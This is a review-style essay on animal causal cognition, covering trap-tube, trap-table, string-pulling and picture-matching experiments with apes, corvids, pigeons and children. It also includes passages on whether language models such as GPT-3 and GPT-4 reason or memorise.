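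An ape that has already learned the task can therefore choose correctly without seeing the string move. But learning the task under a lid is hard even for an ape that has seen the real strings, so the failures of apes that started with the covered version are weak evidence for structural knowledge. The useful comparison is with the apes that solved the uncovered version first and then failed with the lid, and there were at most six of them.

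Distance is another lean explanation, because the gap on the lid was separate from the string that the ape pulled. In 1954 Gerald McClearn and Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys had more trouble learning which of two cues to choose when the cues were further from the place the monkeys touched. A similar difficulty could make an ape ignore the lid even if it knew nothing about how strings work. Chimpanzees and orangutans have also learned to choose correctly between real strips of paper but failed with painted strips that looked very similar, so the effect does not depend on this lid.

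A lean theorist can also deny that association predicts equal learning. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that rats readily link a taste with later sickness, and a light and noise with a shock, but do not readily link the taste with shock or the light and noise with sickness. All three cues had been present before both outcomes. Evolution has plausibly prepared rats to learn some links faster than others, and few people would conclude that rats understand poisoning. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this pattern, because it gives each cue one learning rate whatever the outcome, but other theories of association can include such biases.

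Supporters of the rich view expect biases too. In *Making inferences about the location of hidden food*, Brauer, Kaminski, Call and colleagues predicted from the animals' ecology that dogs would be especially good at using human pointing and apes at using physical cues.

Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks*, agree that apes are more sensitive to causal cues than to arbitrary ones, but attribute this to evolution and a lifetime of lifting and pulling things. Their own chimpanzees could drag a block by a rope draped around a peg only if they pulled both ends together. Five of the seven mastered this within three trials. Povinelli and Henley say that an ape could do so by tracking what it sees, namely that the block stays put when it pulls one end and moves when it pulls both.

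They add that even perfect first choices would not prove higher-order reasoning. A task must resemble an animal's past experience enough to make sense to it, and nobody knows how different the task must be before perceptual knowledge is no longer enough. This is a fair warning, but it also means that no result from a new task could count against their own explanation. A perceptual system that responds differently to the same gap depending on what the string does is also close to what Seed and colleagues call structural knowledge.

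A better control would use the logic of the goggles test. Two groups of apes would first handle strings on a raised sheet. For one group, the strings would slide freely and pull the food. For the other, they would be fixed decoys above hidden working strings. Both groups would then see the same sheet, with one whole string and one broken one, and choose which of two identical handles to pull. The experimenters would hide all movement and reward every choice, so the apes could not learn the answer during the test.

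The groups should choose alike if distance or an evolved attraction to unbroken strings explains the earlier results, but only the first group should avoid the gap if apes represent what a string does. Povinelli and Henley could still call that knowledge perceptual, but a fixed preference for a certain look would not explain the difference between the groups.

Other evidence complicates Call's contrast. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes moved food through a maze with traps. Those using a stick did no better when they could see how the traps worked than when they had only coloured markers, so causal information does not always help. Apes can also infer causes from which events occur together, as Volter (2016) found in *Great apes and children infer causal relations*, although in one condition they succeeded only after seeing the effects of their own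 actions. Apes may therefore learn arbitrary relations well when the mechanism is hidden, and ignore arbitrary cues mainly when they can see a mechanism that makes those cues look irrelevant. That would support the rich view, since prior knowledge would be interfering with learning. Civelek, Call and Seed (2020), in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, still called it controversial whether apes go beyond associative learning when they exploit causes.

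### The rich view of language models

In 2008 Keith Holyoak helped argue that only humans reason about higher-order relations, but he later defended a rich view of a language model. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained mainly to predict text. One test, modelled on a well-known intelligence test, used grids of digits with the last entry missing. In a simple case, the rows might be 1 2 3, then 3 4 5, then 5 6 and a blank. The researchers made the grids themselves, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

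GPT-3 did as well as university students or better on most of the grids, without any training on them. It also did well on verbal analogies and letter strings, though other researchers have disputed the letter-string results. Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that a general ability to find analogies had emerged from training on text. They suggested that learning to predict such large and varied text may have forced the model to develop mechanisms like those behind human analogy. They also reported clear limits. When they asked GPT-3 how to move gumballs between two bowls using household objects, it often proposed elaborate methods that could not work.

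Later papers make stronger claims. In 2025 Webb, Yukang Yang and colleagues reported that several language models contain mechanisms that convert particular words into abstract variables, and argued that these mechanisms support genuine abstract reasoning. In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current models already have human-level general intelligence. They rejected the "parrot" description partly because models solve newly written mathematics problems and because training on computer code improves their reasoning on other subjects.

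The comparison of causal and arbitrary cues is hard to repeat with language models. A model may learn a causal relation faster simply because its training text describes that relation many times, so the objection from prior experience is especially strong here. The case for the rich view therefore relies more on new problems and on the range of subjects in which models succeed. A wide range makes it less plausible that each success has its own shortcut, but it does not show how a model reached any particular answer, since the same model could reason through one problem and retrieve the answer to another.

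## The graded view: competence is partial and mixed

If a language model can reason through one problem and retrieve the answer to the next, whether it reasons depends on the problem. Daniel Hanus, who ran the juice-bottle experiments with Call, raised a similar doubt about animals in 2016, asking whether the contrast between associative learning and causal reasoning is useful or merely a battle against straw men. Newer theories of association include cognitive components, whereas the traditional view held that associations form automatically, so ruling them out seemed to leave only reasoning. An animal that does more than form simple associations may still not think about causes as people do.

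Both sides already accept a middle ground between association and reasoning. Seed and her colleagues call it structural knowledge, while Penn and Povinelli describe associations biased towards physically relevant cues. Neither account explains in detail how two species in this middle ground might differ.

### Sources, integration and explicitness

The philosopher Tobias Starzak and the psychologist Russell Gray proposed in 2021 that researchers measure what animals can do with causal information before asking whether they understand causes. Their model has three dimensions, each running from 0 (no ability) to 1 (unconstrained ability).

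- **Sources** are the ways an animal learns about causes: from its own actions, from watching others act, or from watching natural events. New Caledonian crows learn readily from their own actions and can judge an object's weight by watching it move in a breeze. They have shown no ability to imitate other crows.
- **Integration** is how well an animal combines different pieces of causal information. In one experiment, two-year-old children learned by watching that one event predicted another, but did not then produce the first event to bring about the second.
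- **Explicitness** is how flexibly an animal can use what it knows. The piping plover, a shorebird, combines many cues to decide whether an intruder is a predator, but then has only one response, which is to pretend that its wing is broken.

Testing whether an animal's knowledge is explicit requires a different experiment from the usual transfer test. Researchers could take an animal that has learned to avoid a trap and give it a task in which it can get the food only by using the trap. The task requires the same knowledge but a different action.

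Each species would occupy a point in the three-dimensional space. If human causal cognition is very different from that of other animals, a large empty region should separate humans from the other species. Starzak and Gray do not assume that humans score 1 on everything, since people also make mistakes about causes.

They have not worked out how to turn behaviour into scores. They suggest averaging the abilities within each dimension, which could hide important differences. Suppose one species scores 1 for learning from its own actions, 0 for learning from others and 0.5 for learning from natural events, while another scores 0.5 for all three. Both average 0.5 on sources, but only the second would learn anything by watching a companion.

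### Comparing errors instead of pass rates

The psychologist Alex Taylor thinks that comparing species by whether they solve a problem has produced much debate and little progress. Taylor called this approach "success-testing" in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015). In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues instead recommend signature testing, which looks for the characteristic errors, limits and biases of each cognitive process.

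Two children may get every addition problem right, one by remembering the answers and the other by counting up from the larger number. The child who counts will take longer over 6 + 4 than over 6 + 2, because there are more steps, so response times can help distinguish the two children.

Halina, in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, reaches a similar recommendation starting from an associative explanation. Unlimited associative learning is an open-ended form of association in which animals can learn about new combinations of features and build on earlier learning. Halina argues that it can explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning. She concludes that researchers should propose a wider range of cognitive hypotheses and study more of the ways animals process information, rather than run more experiments to reject unlimited associative learning.

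### Three meanings of "graded"

Suppose ten animals each face the same ten conflict items, and half of their hundred choices follow the abstract rule. The total is the same in every row of this table, but what the animals know or do differs from row to row.

| What "graded" means | Pattern in the hundred choices |
|---|---|
| Each animal knows the rule, but only for some kinds of item | All ten animals get the same five items right |
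| Each animal uses the rule on some trials and the surface cue on others | Each animal gets about five right, but which five varies between animals and between repeats of the test |
| Some animals use the rule and others use the surface cue | Five animals get everything right and five get everything wrong |

If a test has only two options, guessing produces the same pattern of answers as switching between strategies. Adding options that fit neither the rule nor the cue would help distinguish the two, because only a guesser should choose them often.

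The philosopher Kim Sterelny describes knowledge limited to certain kinds of object as "narrow-banded". *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of whether these crows, which make tools from plant material, understand causes only when stick-like objects are involved. The crows could drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach. They had to learn to drop the stones, but then strongly preferred large ones. The researchers concluded that the crows' causal knowledge extends beyond sticks.

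Children, for example, mix strategies when they do arithmetic. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Siegler found that their average solution times fitted the theory that they count up from the larger number. But the children reported doing this on only about a third of the problems. Each child used several methods, and averaging the times hid this.

Differences between individuals can be just as easy to miss. *Individual differences in category learning* reports that when similarity and a rule put an item in different categories, some people followed similarity and others followed the rule. Their descriptions of how they learned predicted their choices, but were unrelated to their working memory or reasoning test scores.

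In *Individual differences*, Elmore, Wright and colleagues (2009) found signs of a similar split among three pigeons that had learned to tell "same" displays from "different" ones. None succeeded with new pictures, but two partly succeeded with new pairings of the familiar pictures. Three birds are too few to show how common each strategy is.

### From memorised displays to a general rule

In a matching task, an animal sees a sample picture and earns food by choosing the picture that matches it. *Position*, a paper on applying methods from animal research to language models, describes chimpanzees that D. N. Farrer tested on this task in 1967. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate discriminations, in effect memorising what to choose in each display, rather than comparing the pictures.

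Anthony Wright devised a test of what pigeons learn in such tasks and reported it in *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies* (1997). He trained each bird on six of the twelve displays that can be made from pictures of an apple, a duck and grapes. A bird that had learned rules such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" would also succeed on the other six, but one that had memorised whole displays would fail. Only a bird that had learned to match in general would succeed with new pictures.

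Pigeons in each group of four had to peck the sample a set number of times before choosing. Those that pecked it once or not at all memorised whole displays. Those that pecked it 20 times trained with only three pictures but matched new ones just as accurately. This shows that an animal that can learn the rule can still fail to transfer it because of how it was trained.

Jeffrey Katz, Wright and their colleagues trained pigeons on a same/different task. A pigeon saw two pictures and a white rectangle, and earned food by pecking the lower picture if the two were the same or the rectangle if they differed. The researchers repeatedly enlarged the set of training pictures and tested the birds with new pictures, using each new picture only once. They call transfer "full" when an animal is as accurate with new pictures as with trained ones.

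Kent Bodily, Katz and Wright ran a similar matching experiment in 2008. In 2015 Thomas Daniel, Wright and Katz reversed the task, so pigeons had to choose the picture that did not match. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* gives comparable results for a food-storing bird of the crow family.

| Animals | Task | Training pictures needed for full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | Same/different | 256 |
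| Pigeons | Matching | 384 |
| Pigeons | Non-matching | 384 |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | Same/different | 128 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | Same/different | Between 64 and 128 |

Longer training does not explain the improvement. Pigeons that kept practising with the original eight same/different pictures never transferred to new ones. Resemblance to the training pictures probably does not explain it either, because people's ratings of how similar the new pictures were to the old ones had little or no correlation with the animals' accuracy. But pigeons may not judge similarity as people do. In some early matching studies, pigeons trained with red and green then succeeded with yellow and blue. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green, so those birds may only have been generalising.

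Associative competition could explain why more pictures help. With three pictures, Daniel's pigeons saw each of twelve displays eight times in a session, so the displays were easy to memorise. With 768 pictures, there were 589,056 possible displays, and the relation between sample and choice was the only cue that reliably predicted food. This explanation uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule's competition between cues, but it also requires that pigeons can perceive a relation as a cue, so the lean and rich explanations are compatible here.

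Katz and Wright (2020) compared six species and concluded that all of them eventually learned the same/different concept fully, some more readily than others. But even full transfer can be limited to one task. Daniel's four pigeons had already shown full transfer on a same/different task with photographs. When they started the non-matching task with three cartoons, they scored only 53% with new cartoons, close to chance.

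### Gradual change or a switch?

*Position* describes the pigeons in the matching experiment as switching from memorisation to a rule. The non-matching results look more gradual. Accuracy with new pictures rose from 53% after training with three pictures to 87.5% after training with 768, with a roughly constant gain of about 4.4 percentage points each time the training set doubled.

An average can rise smoothly even if each bird switches suddenly, as long as the birds switch at different times. The published statistics make that explanation unlikely here. The straight line gives an accuracy of about 79% after training with 192 pictures. Three birds at 88% and one at 50% would produce nearly the same average, but their scores would vary so much that the t statistic (the average lead over chance divided by its standard error) would be only 3. The reported value was above 10.9, so all four birds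 had probably learned to transfer to some extent.

The birds' mistakes also changed. When Daniel and his colleagues enlarged the set to 6 and then 12 pictures, the pigeons were right on about 85% of trials if the correct picture was familiar, but on only 53% if it was new. With 96 and 192 pictures, accuracy depended on the sample instead, at 89% if it was familiar and 76% if it was not. With 384 or more, familiarity no longer made a significant difference. These changes suggest a series of partial strategies. A bird that is right on 79% of trials might compare the pictures on about three-quarters of trials and guess on the rest, or it might compare them less reliably on every trial.

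### Memorisation and reasoning in one language model

Researchers can vary the training of small language models, much as Katz and Wright did with pigeons, but few can retrain a large one. Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy varied the test instead. In 2024 they asked GPT-4 and two other models to decode words written in a shift cipher and show their working. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "stay" into "tubz".

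They tested three influences on accuracy. If a model has memorised particular ciphers, it should do best with shifts that are common in its training text. If it works through the alphabet and sometimes slips, it should make more mistakes when decoding takes more steps. If it favours likely text, it should do better when the decoded word is probable.

A shift of 13 requires the most steps, because a model can decode a larger shift in fewer steps by going the other way round the alphabet. It is also the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. The models generally did worse as the number of steps increased, but accuracy rose sharply at 13. Making the decoded word more probable raised GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%. The researchers concluded that the models relied on both memorisation and an error-prone form of genuine reasoning.

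The three influences may not come from three separate mechanisms. A single process that decoded one letter at a time and favoured likely words would be sensitive to both steps and probability. The jump at 13 is better evidence of a mixture. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. McCoy and his colleagues later found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, often did much better but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text.

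### Does the graded view predict anything?

The claim that competence lies "somewhere in between" can fit any result if researchers choose the dimensions after seeing the data. The narrower claims do not have this problem. The proposal that crows understand only stick-like objects had a limit fixed in advance, and the experiments with stones counted against it. The pigeon results also suggest a testable prediction that transfer in a new group should improve with each doubling of the training set, even before transfer becomes full.

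Starzak and Gray's model is harder to test. One of its dimensions, explicitness, covers adjusting an action to new circumstances, using the same means for different goals, and solving new problems without much trial and error. They acknowledge that an animal's success at one of these may not predict its success at the others. If it does not, explicitness is not a single dimension. Researchers could check by assigning tasks to dimensions before collecting results, then testing whether species that do well on one task also do well on others in the same dimension. Without such a check, the model is useful for organising results but does not yet predict them.

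## Does the solution survive a change of appearance? The trap-tube experiments

Since the 1990s, researchers have used the trap tube to test whether an animal knows how an obstacle works or only what it looks like. The apparatus is a horizontal transparent tube, open at both ends. A hole in the middle of its floor leads down into a short closed well, called the trap. A piece of food lies in the tube just to the right of the hole, out of the animal's reach. The animal has a stick almost as thick as the tube is wide, so it can push the food but cannot hook it. A stick inserted at the left end passes over the hole and pushes the food out at the right, while a stick inserted at the right end pushes the food into the trap. When the food starts to the left of the hole, the right end is the correct one.

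An animal could succeed because it expects food to fall into a hole. It could also succeed by learning to insert the stick at whichever end is farther from the food. This rule always works when the trap is in the middle, and an animal that follows it doesn't need to look at the trap.

### Turning the trap upside down

Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave four capuchin monkeys the trap-tube task in 1994. After 120 trials, only one monkey had solved it. The researchers then turned the tube over, so that the trap stuck up from the top and could no longer catch anything. The monkey kept inserting the stick at the far end, and the researchers concluded that she had learned where to put it without understanding the trap.

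The same monkey failed a more informative test, a conflict item in which the distance rule favoured the wrong end. The researchers moved the trap away from the middle of the tube and placed the food between the trap and the centre. She got the food on only 20% of trials because she kept using the far end.

In 1995 Limongelli, Sarah Boysen and Visalberghi tested five chimpanzees, two of which learned the original task over 140 trials. With the trap off-centre, one made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. Neither kept to the distance rule for long, though both may have started with it and dropped it after losing some food. They may also have learned to push food away from the trap, which works wherever the trap is, even if the chimpanzee doesn't know why.

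Daniel Povinelli and James Reaux gave the original task to four more chimpanzees, and one, Megan, solved it. When they inverted the trap, she inserted the stick at the far end on 39 of 40 trials. They took this as evidence that she did not understand how the trap worked.

However, Seed and colleagues point out that an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so it has no reason to stop. Failing to avoid the inverted trap is ambiguous too. If an animal has learned to avoid a hole in the floor, inverting the tube removes that cue, and the animal will choose at random whether or not it understands traps. In a 2004 study of woodpecker finches, only one of six birds solved the tube. In its successful trials, it often inserted the stick at both ends, which suggests that it was correcting itself rather than foreseeing the outcome. Yet this bird did not avoid the inverted trap.

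### People with harmless traps

In 2005, Francisco Silva, Dana Page and Kathleen Silva showed that the inverted trap reveals little about whether a subject understands traps. They asked ten students to push sweets out of tubes. When the traps worked and the task had a solution, the students were right on all 50 trials. When the traps were inverted and the sweet was nearer one end, they inserted the stick at the end farther from the sweet on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. The students presumably understood traps, so the same behaviour in Megan does not show that she didn't.

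They do not seem to have been avoiding the inverted trap either, since they used the far end on 16 of 20 trials with a tube that had no trap. When the sweet lay midway between the ends of a tube with inverted traps, they chose each end equally often. Pushing from the far end moves the sweet the shortest distance, and the food in Megan's tube was also always nearer one end.

Silva and his colleagues found real avoidance of a harmless trap with another apparatus, the trap-table. In Povinelli and Reaux's version, a chimpanzee chooses between two rakes, each with food in front of it. On one side, a hole lies between the food and the chimpanzee. On the other is a painted rectangle of the same size. Only one of their six chimpanzees chose correctly more often than chance overall. Silva's group showed 19 students drawings of two versions of the table, both with the hole moved out of the food's path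 so that either rake would work. In the two versions, 15 and 16 students chose the side without a hole, and most said this made losing the food less likely. Someone may therefore avoid a harmless trap because they understand how traps work.

The same psychologists also tested cats, one of which learned to avoid the working hole almost perfectly after ten trials, then chose both sides equally when the hole was harmless. They thought the standards applied to Megan were probably wrong, because by those standards this cat understood traps better than chimpanzees did. Megan's 39 choices are therefore no evidence against understanding. The capuchin's failure with the off-centre trap still counts as evidence against it, because she lost food by failing.

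### Two traps in one tube

In a better control, the animal loses the food if it chooses wrongly. For *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Amanda Seed, with Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, built a tube with two traps for rooks, birds of the crow family that do not usually use tools in the wild. The food started between the traps, and the bird chose which way to pull it. The traps looked alike except for a black disc. A disc at the bottom made a closed well, which caught the food. A disc at the top made a bridge, which the food slid across. With no disc, the food fell through the trap to where the bird could get it.

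| Design | The two traps | Other features | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well and bridge | Ends open | Across the bridge |
| B | Well and chute | Space below the tube | Down the chute |
| C | Bridge and chute | Ends plugged | Down the chute |
| D | Bridge and chute | Tube resting on the shelf | Across the bridge |

Designs C and D contain the same two traps, one on each side, so a general wariness of traps does not help the bird. The correct choice of trap is reversed between the designs because the food cannot leave by the ends in C and cannot drop out below in D. A bird with a fixed preference for either trap would do well on one design and badly on the other.

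Seven of the eight rooks learned design A or B, in 30 to 140 trials, and each of the seven then solved the other design immediately. They could have done this by avoiding a disc at the bottom. Neither C nor D has such a disc, so a bird that knew only this rule would have to guess. Six of the seven performed at chance on both C and D.

The seventh rook passed both designs. A guessing bird gets at least 15 out of 20 right about 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds would do so on both designs is about 0.3%. Quick learning is harder to rule out because each test ran for 20 trials, though no bird had learned the original task in fewer than 30. The researchers suggested that this rook might have abstracted a rule without understanding any unobservable force.

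In a separate 2007 study, Sabine Tebbich and her colleagues gave seven rooks a tube with one trap and a stick already in place, so the birds only had to pull. Three learned the task, but none passed either of two new transfer tests. The success of one rook in the earlier study is therefore not typical of the species.

Researchers have since given versions of the four designs to other animals and to children. Seed's chimpanzees moved the food through a box with their fingers. Laurie O'Neill and colleagues built a table on which macaws used their beaks to push a food container along one of two lanes (described in Rössler and Auersperg, 2022, *Recent developments in parrot cognition*). Parrots had failed most earlier trap tests, and the table required no tool.

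| Subjects | Learned design A or B | Passed both C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 7 of 8 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Blue-throated macaws | 7 of 9 | 0 |
| Great green macaws | 3 of 9 | 0 |
| Children aged 2½ and 3½ | 12 of 16 | 11 |

One macaw passed C but not D, and a year later one of five great green macaws passed D but not C. A fixed preference for the chute would produce the first result, and a fixed preference for the bridge would produce the second. If O'Neill had used only one of the two designs, the bird that passed it might have seemed to understand the apparatus.

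Most children who learned the task transferred it. But when a lid covered the traps and stickers marked their positions, none of the 3½-year-olds and only half of the 6½-year-olds succeeded in 40 trials, as with the covered strings. Two of the children who failed noticed the stickers but nearly always moved the reward towards the one that marked the trap. The apparatus affects children's performance too. All eight 3½-year-olds solved the uncovered box, but Horner and Whiten (2007) found that three- and four-year-olds struggled with a trap tube that five- and six-year-olds mastered.

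The chimpanzees did better on another kind of transfer. Seed and her colleagues gave them a new apparatus that differed from the box in size, shape, colour and material. The experienced chimpanzees solved it quickly, while all but one of a group of newcomers failed to solve it within 150 trials. The experienced group cannot have relied on the old box's colour or shape. But they had also practised moving food slowly past obstacles, which might help even an animal that knows nothing about how traps work. Researchers could test this by training a third group on a box without traps.

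### New Caledonian crows at the tube and the table

The clearest reported transfer between tasks that look different comes from New Caledonian crows. In 2009 Alex Taylor, Russell Gray and their colleagues gave six crows a tube with two traps, one with a hole in the floor that food could fall into and one without a hole, which food slid past. Three of the crows learned to avoid the hole within 150 trials.

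The researchers then removed features that had been reliable cues but had no effect on the food, such as a blue rim around the hole. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, reports that the three crows still succeeded. They also solved a trap-table, where they had to choose between two pieces of food, one behind a hole. The table looked quite different from the tube, so stimulus generalisation from colour or overall shape is unlikely to explain their success.

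The crows might instead have been born with a tendency to avoid holes. Taylor and his colleagues tested this with eight crows that had never seen the trap tube. None performed above chance on the trap-table in 20 trials. Of the 14 crows they had now tested on the table, only the three that had learned the tube succeeded. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 364 chance that the three birds that succeeded on the table were the three that had learned the tube.

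The three crows probably solved the table using something they had learned from the tube, rather than because they were cleverer or keener than the rest. Half of the first group had learned the tube, so several of the eight newcomers could probably have learned it too. If general ability were enough for the table, some of those newcomers should have passed.

The three crows might have learned only a spatial rule, such as "never pull food past a hole". Taylor and his colleagues had also given them the original tube upside down, with the hole in its upper surface. A crow following the spatial rule should have kept avoiding the hole, but none of the three preferred either end. The researchers concluded that the crows had used a causal relation rather than a spatial one.

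This result has the same weakness as other findings from inverted tubes. It counts against a rule of avoiding holes in any position, but a crow with the slightly narrower rule "never pull food over a hole in the floor" would also have ignored the inverted hole and passed the trap-table. The evidence supports the idea that the crows had an abstract category of holes in a surface, but it doesn't show that they knew why such holes matter.

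Another transfer supports this narrower reading. The crows had to choose between a hole with a base, which would trap the food, and a hole without one, which would let it fall through. All three crows failed. They had learned to look for the hole, and both sides now had one. Seven rooks had succeeded in choosing between a well and a chute in design B, probably because they had learned to look for the disc at the bottom.

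Taylor and his colleagues thought the crows had learned a "proximate causal regularity", roughly that food falls into holes, without inferring gravity. A crow that understood gravity would have known that a hole lets food fall and a base stops it, so it would have paid attention to the base immediately. Their interpretation agrees with Vonk and Povinelli's unobservability hypothesis.

But the failure has other possible explanations. To recognise that a base holds food, the crows had to know that it was solid, which Seed and Call would class as structural knowledge. They may therefore have lacked more than the concept of gravity. Their training may also have misled them. They had lost the food in the original tube's only hole, so when there were two holes, they may have expected to lose it in either one.

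Taylor also cites experiments in which crows learned to push a platform with their beaks to release food. When the platform was out of reach, they dropped objects onto it, but showed no preference for heavy objects over those too light to work. They seem to have repeated the contact with the platform without considering how hard the object would hit it. But the species' success with objects moving in a breeze suggests that these crows know something about weight, even if they did not use it here.

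He thinks it is too early to conclude that the crows cannot reason about unobservable causes, because the tests jump from visible cues straight to forces such as gravity. He suggests using a series of very similar tasks to test whether a crow can infer first a hidden object, then a hidden mechanism, and then an invisible force. A crow that passed the first two and failed the third would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than a crow that failed with two holes.

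### Apes do better when they can pull

Some of the apes' failures came from the design of the apparatus. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call made the tube wide enough for an ape to reach past the food with the stick and pull it closer. Nine of ten apes preferred to pull. Three solved the task in an average of 44 trials, far fewer than in earlier studies. None of the three avoided the inverted trap.

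The three apes then failed when they could only push. Pushing food away may be so unnatural for apes that it makes it harder for them to use what they know, in which case the early studies underestimated them. But the apes may just as easily have learned which pulling movement worked with each arrangement, which would not have helped them when they had to push. Both explanations predict better results with pulling, so the improvement alone does not show that the apes understood traps.

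An animal's first choices are better evidence than its later ones because it has had no chance to learn the answer during the test. Girndt, Meier and Call tested 37 apes on the trap-table in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*. When two rakes were already in position, as in Povinelli's experiment, the chimpanzees chose at random in the first ten trials. When they had a single tool and decided for themselves where to insert it, 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial. However, a tendency to avoid holes would have produced the same choice.

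Gema Martin-Ordas and Call separated these explanations with a platform that had two holes, one open and one covered with clear plastic. The experimenter hid food under one of two cups in the middle, then slid each cup sideways across the nearest hole. Food dragged over the open hole would have fallen through, so only the other cup could still hold food. The apes chose that cup more often than chance, even on the first trial. In a control, the experimenter kept both holes covered while moving the cups, then opened one. The apes saw the same final arrangement but chose at random. They were evidently considering what had happened to the food as the cups moved, rather than avoiding the cup beside the open hole.

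Apes did not transfer such knowledge well from one trap to another. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, gave 20 apes a trap tube that let them pull the food and a platform shaped like an upside-down U. On the platform, the food lay in the middle of the crosspiece with a hole to one side. The ape had to use a stick to slide the food away from the hole, then pull it down the arm on that side. Each ape had 36 trials on each task, except a gorilla that stopped early. Half the apes began with the tube.

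| | Solved the platform | Did not solve the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the tube | 5 | 3 |
| Did not solve the tube | 7 | 5 |

If the two abilities were unrelated, about 4.8 apes should have solved both tasks, and five did. The correlation between scores on the two tasks was only 0.13. As a group, the apes were not reliably above chance on the first trial of either task, with 14 of 20 correct on the platform and 12 of 20 on the tube. Martin-Ordas and colleagues suggested that apes may understand a particular trap without recognising that another works the same way.

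The comparison with the crows is not quite fair. Taylor's crows moved on to the table after mastering the tube, whereas the apes changed tasks after a fixed number of trials. Many apes had not solved the first task, so they had little to transfer. Success also depended heavily on the equipment. Eight of the 20 apes solved this tube within 36 trials, while only one of 22 apes in earlier studies had done so. Mulcahy and Call's tube also allowed pulling, but it was more than twice as long, which probably made the food harder to control. An ape's score on one trap task is therefore an unreliable measure of what it could transfer to another.

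In *Assessing generalization within and between trap tasks in the great apes*, Martin-Ordas and Call (2009) compared four trap tasks and found positive correlations between performance on some of them. They concluded that apes know something about what traps do to slow-moving, unsupported objects. That knowledge was still affected by practice and by the particular task, and may not have been abstract enough for the apes to see what different traps had in common.

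## Insight or moment-to-moment feedback? The string-pulling experiments

An animal that needs 50 or 100 trials to master a trap tube has had plenty of chances to learn by association. Some birds, however, solve string-pulling problems within seconds of first seeing them. A piece of meat hangs from a perch on a string, too far down for the bird to reach. The bird leans over, pulls up a length of string with its beak, steps on the loop to stop it slipping back, and repeats this until it can reach the meat. Jacobs and Osvath (2015), in *The string-pulling paradigm in comparative psychology*, counted over 200 studies of such tasks, covering more than 160 species of birds and mammals.

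The biologist Bernd Heinrich made the test famous with ravens. Heinrich (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of Insight in Common Ravens*, asked whether they solve it by insight, which he described elsewhere as "mental scenario building". A bird with this kind of insight imagines the results of various actions and performs the promising ones. Jacobs (2017), in *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids*, recounts that Heinrich's young ravens pecked and yanked at the string without success when they were three or four months old. Two years later, most pulled the string up immediately, though they had not encountered food on strings in between.

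In 2005 Heinrich and Bugnyar, in *Testing problem solving in ravens*, repeated the test with six one-year-old ravens, controlling for fear of the string, competition and learning from other birds. The ravens first tried several other ways of reaching the meat, and then five of the six suddenly performed the whole sequence of pulling up the string and stepping on it. Few other birds do this. Adult canaries and greenfinches cannot solve the ordinary task, and only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins solved it within an hour. All these birds can learn from the results of their actions, so that ability alone did not seem to explain the ravens' success.

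Researchers do not agree on what "insight" means. *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024) collects definitions from animal studies, some of which require only a sudden solution without visible trial and error. By that standard the ravens showed insight, whatever caused their behaviour. Heinrich's definition specifies a cause, which experiments can test.

### A small reward at every pull

*An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (Taylor, Medina and colleagues, 2010) proposed a rival explanation. A curious bird tugs at the string and sees the meat rise. If it happens to step on the string, the meat stays closer than before. The sight of food coming nearer and staying there may itself be rewarding, so the bird repeats what it has just done. This process, called perceptual-motor feedback, resembles the conditioned reinforcement in Heyes's rustling banana paper,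 except that the rewarding event is a movement instead of a sound.

Under this hypothesis, a bird that succeeds on its first trial may have learned the solution during that trial. If it needs four pulls to raise the meat, it sees the results of the first three before it makes the fourth, and only the first pull comes before any feedback. To separate insight from feedback, an experimenter has to hide or delay the movement of the food. A bird that has already imagined the solution should keep pulling, while one that depends on seeing progress should falter.

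Taylor and colleagues tried this with 12 wild New Caledonian crows. They hung a plywood board under a perch and ran the string through a three-centimetre-wide hole in it. A crow could see the meat below only when it stood directly over the hole. Even from there, it may have had trouble judging whether the meat was getting closer, since people find this hard when an object comes straight at them.

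The 12 crows formed three groups of four, and each crow had ten trials with the board.

| Group | Experience before the board | Solved the task | Trial of first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Ten trials with an ordinary hanging string | 4 of 4 | Between 1 and 6 |
| Naive | No string pulling | 1 of 4 | 5 |
| Mirror | No string pulling, but practice in finding food with a mirror | 2 of 4 | 3 and 5 |

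With the ordinary string, three of the four experienced crows had obtained the meat on their first trial. The researchers measured efficiency by the pull-step ratio, the percentage of pulls that a crow followed with a step. Counting only what happened after the first pull-step, the average ratio fell from 96.5% to 55.7% with the board, and the crows made ten times as many errors.

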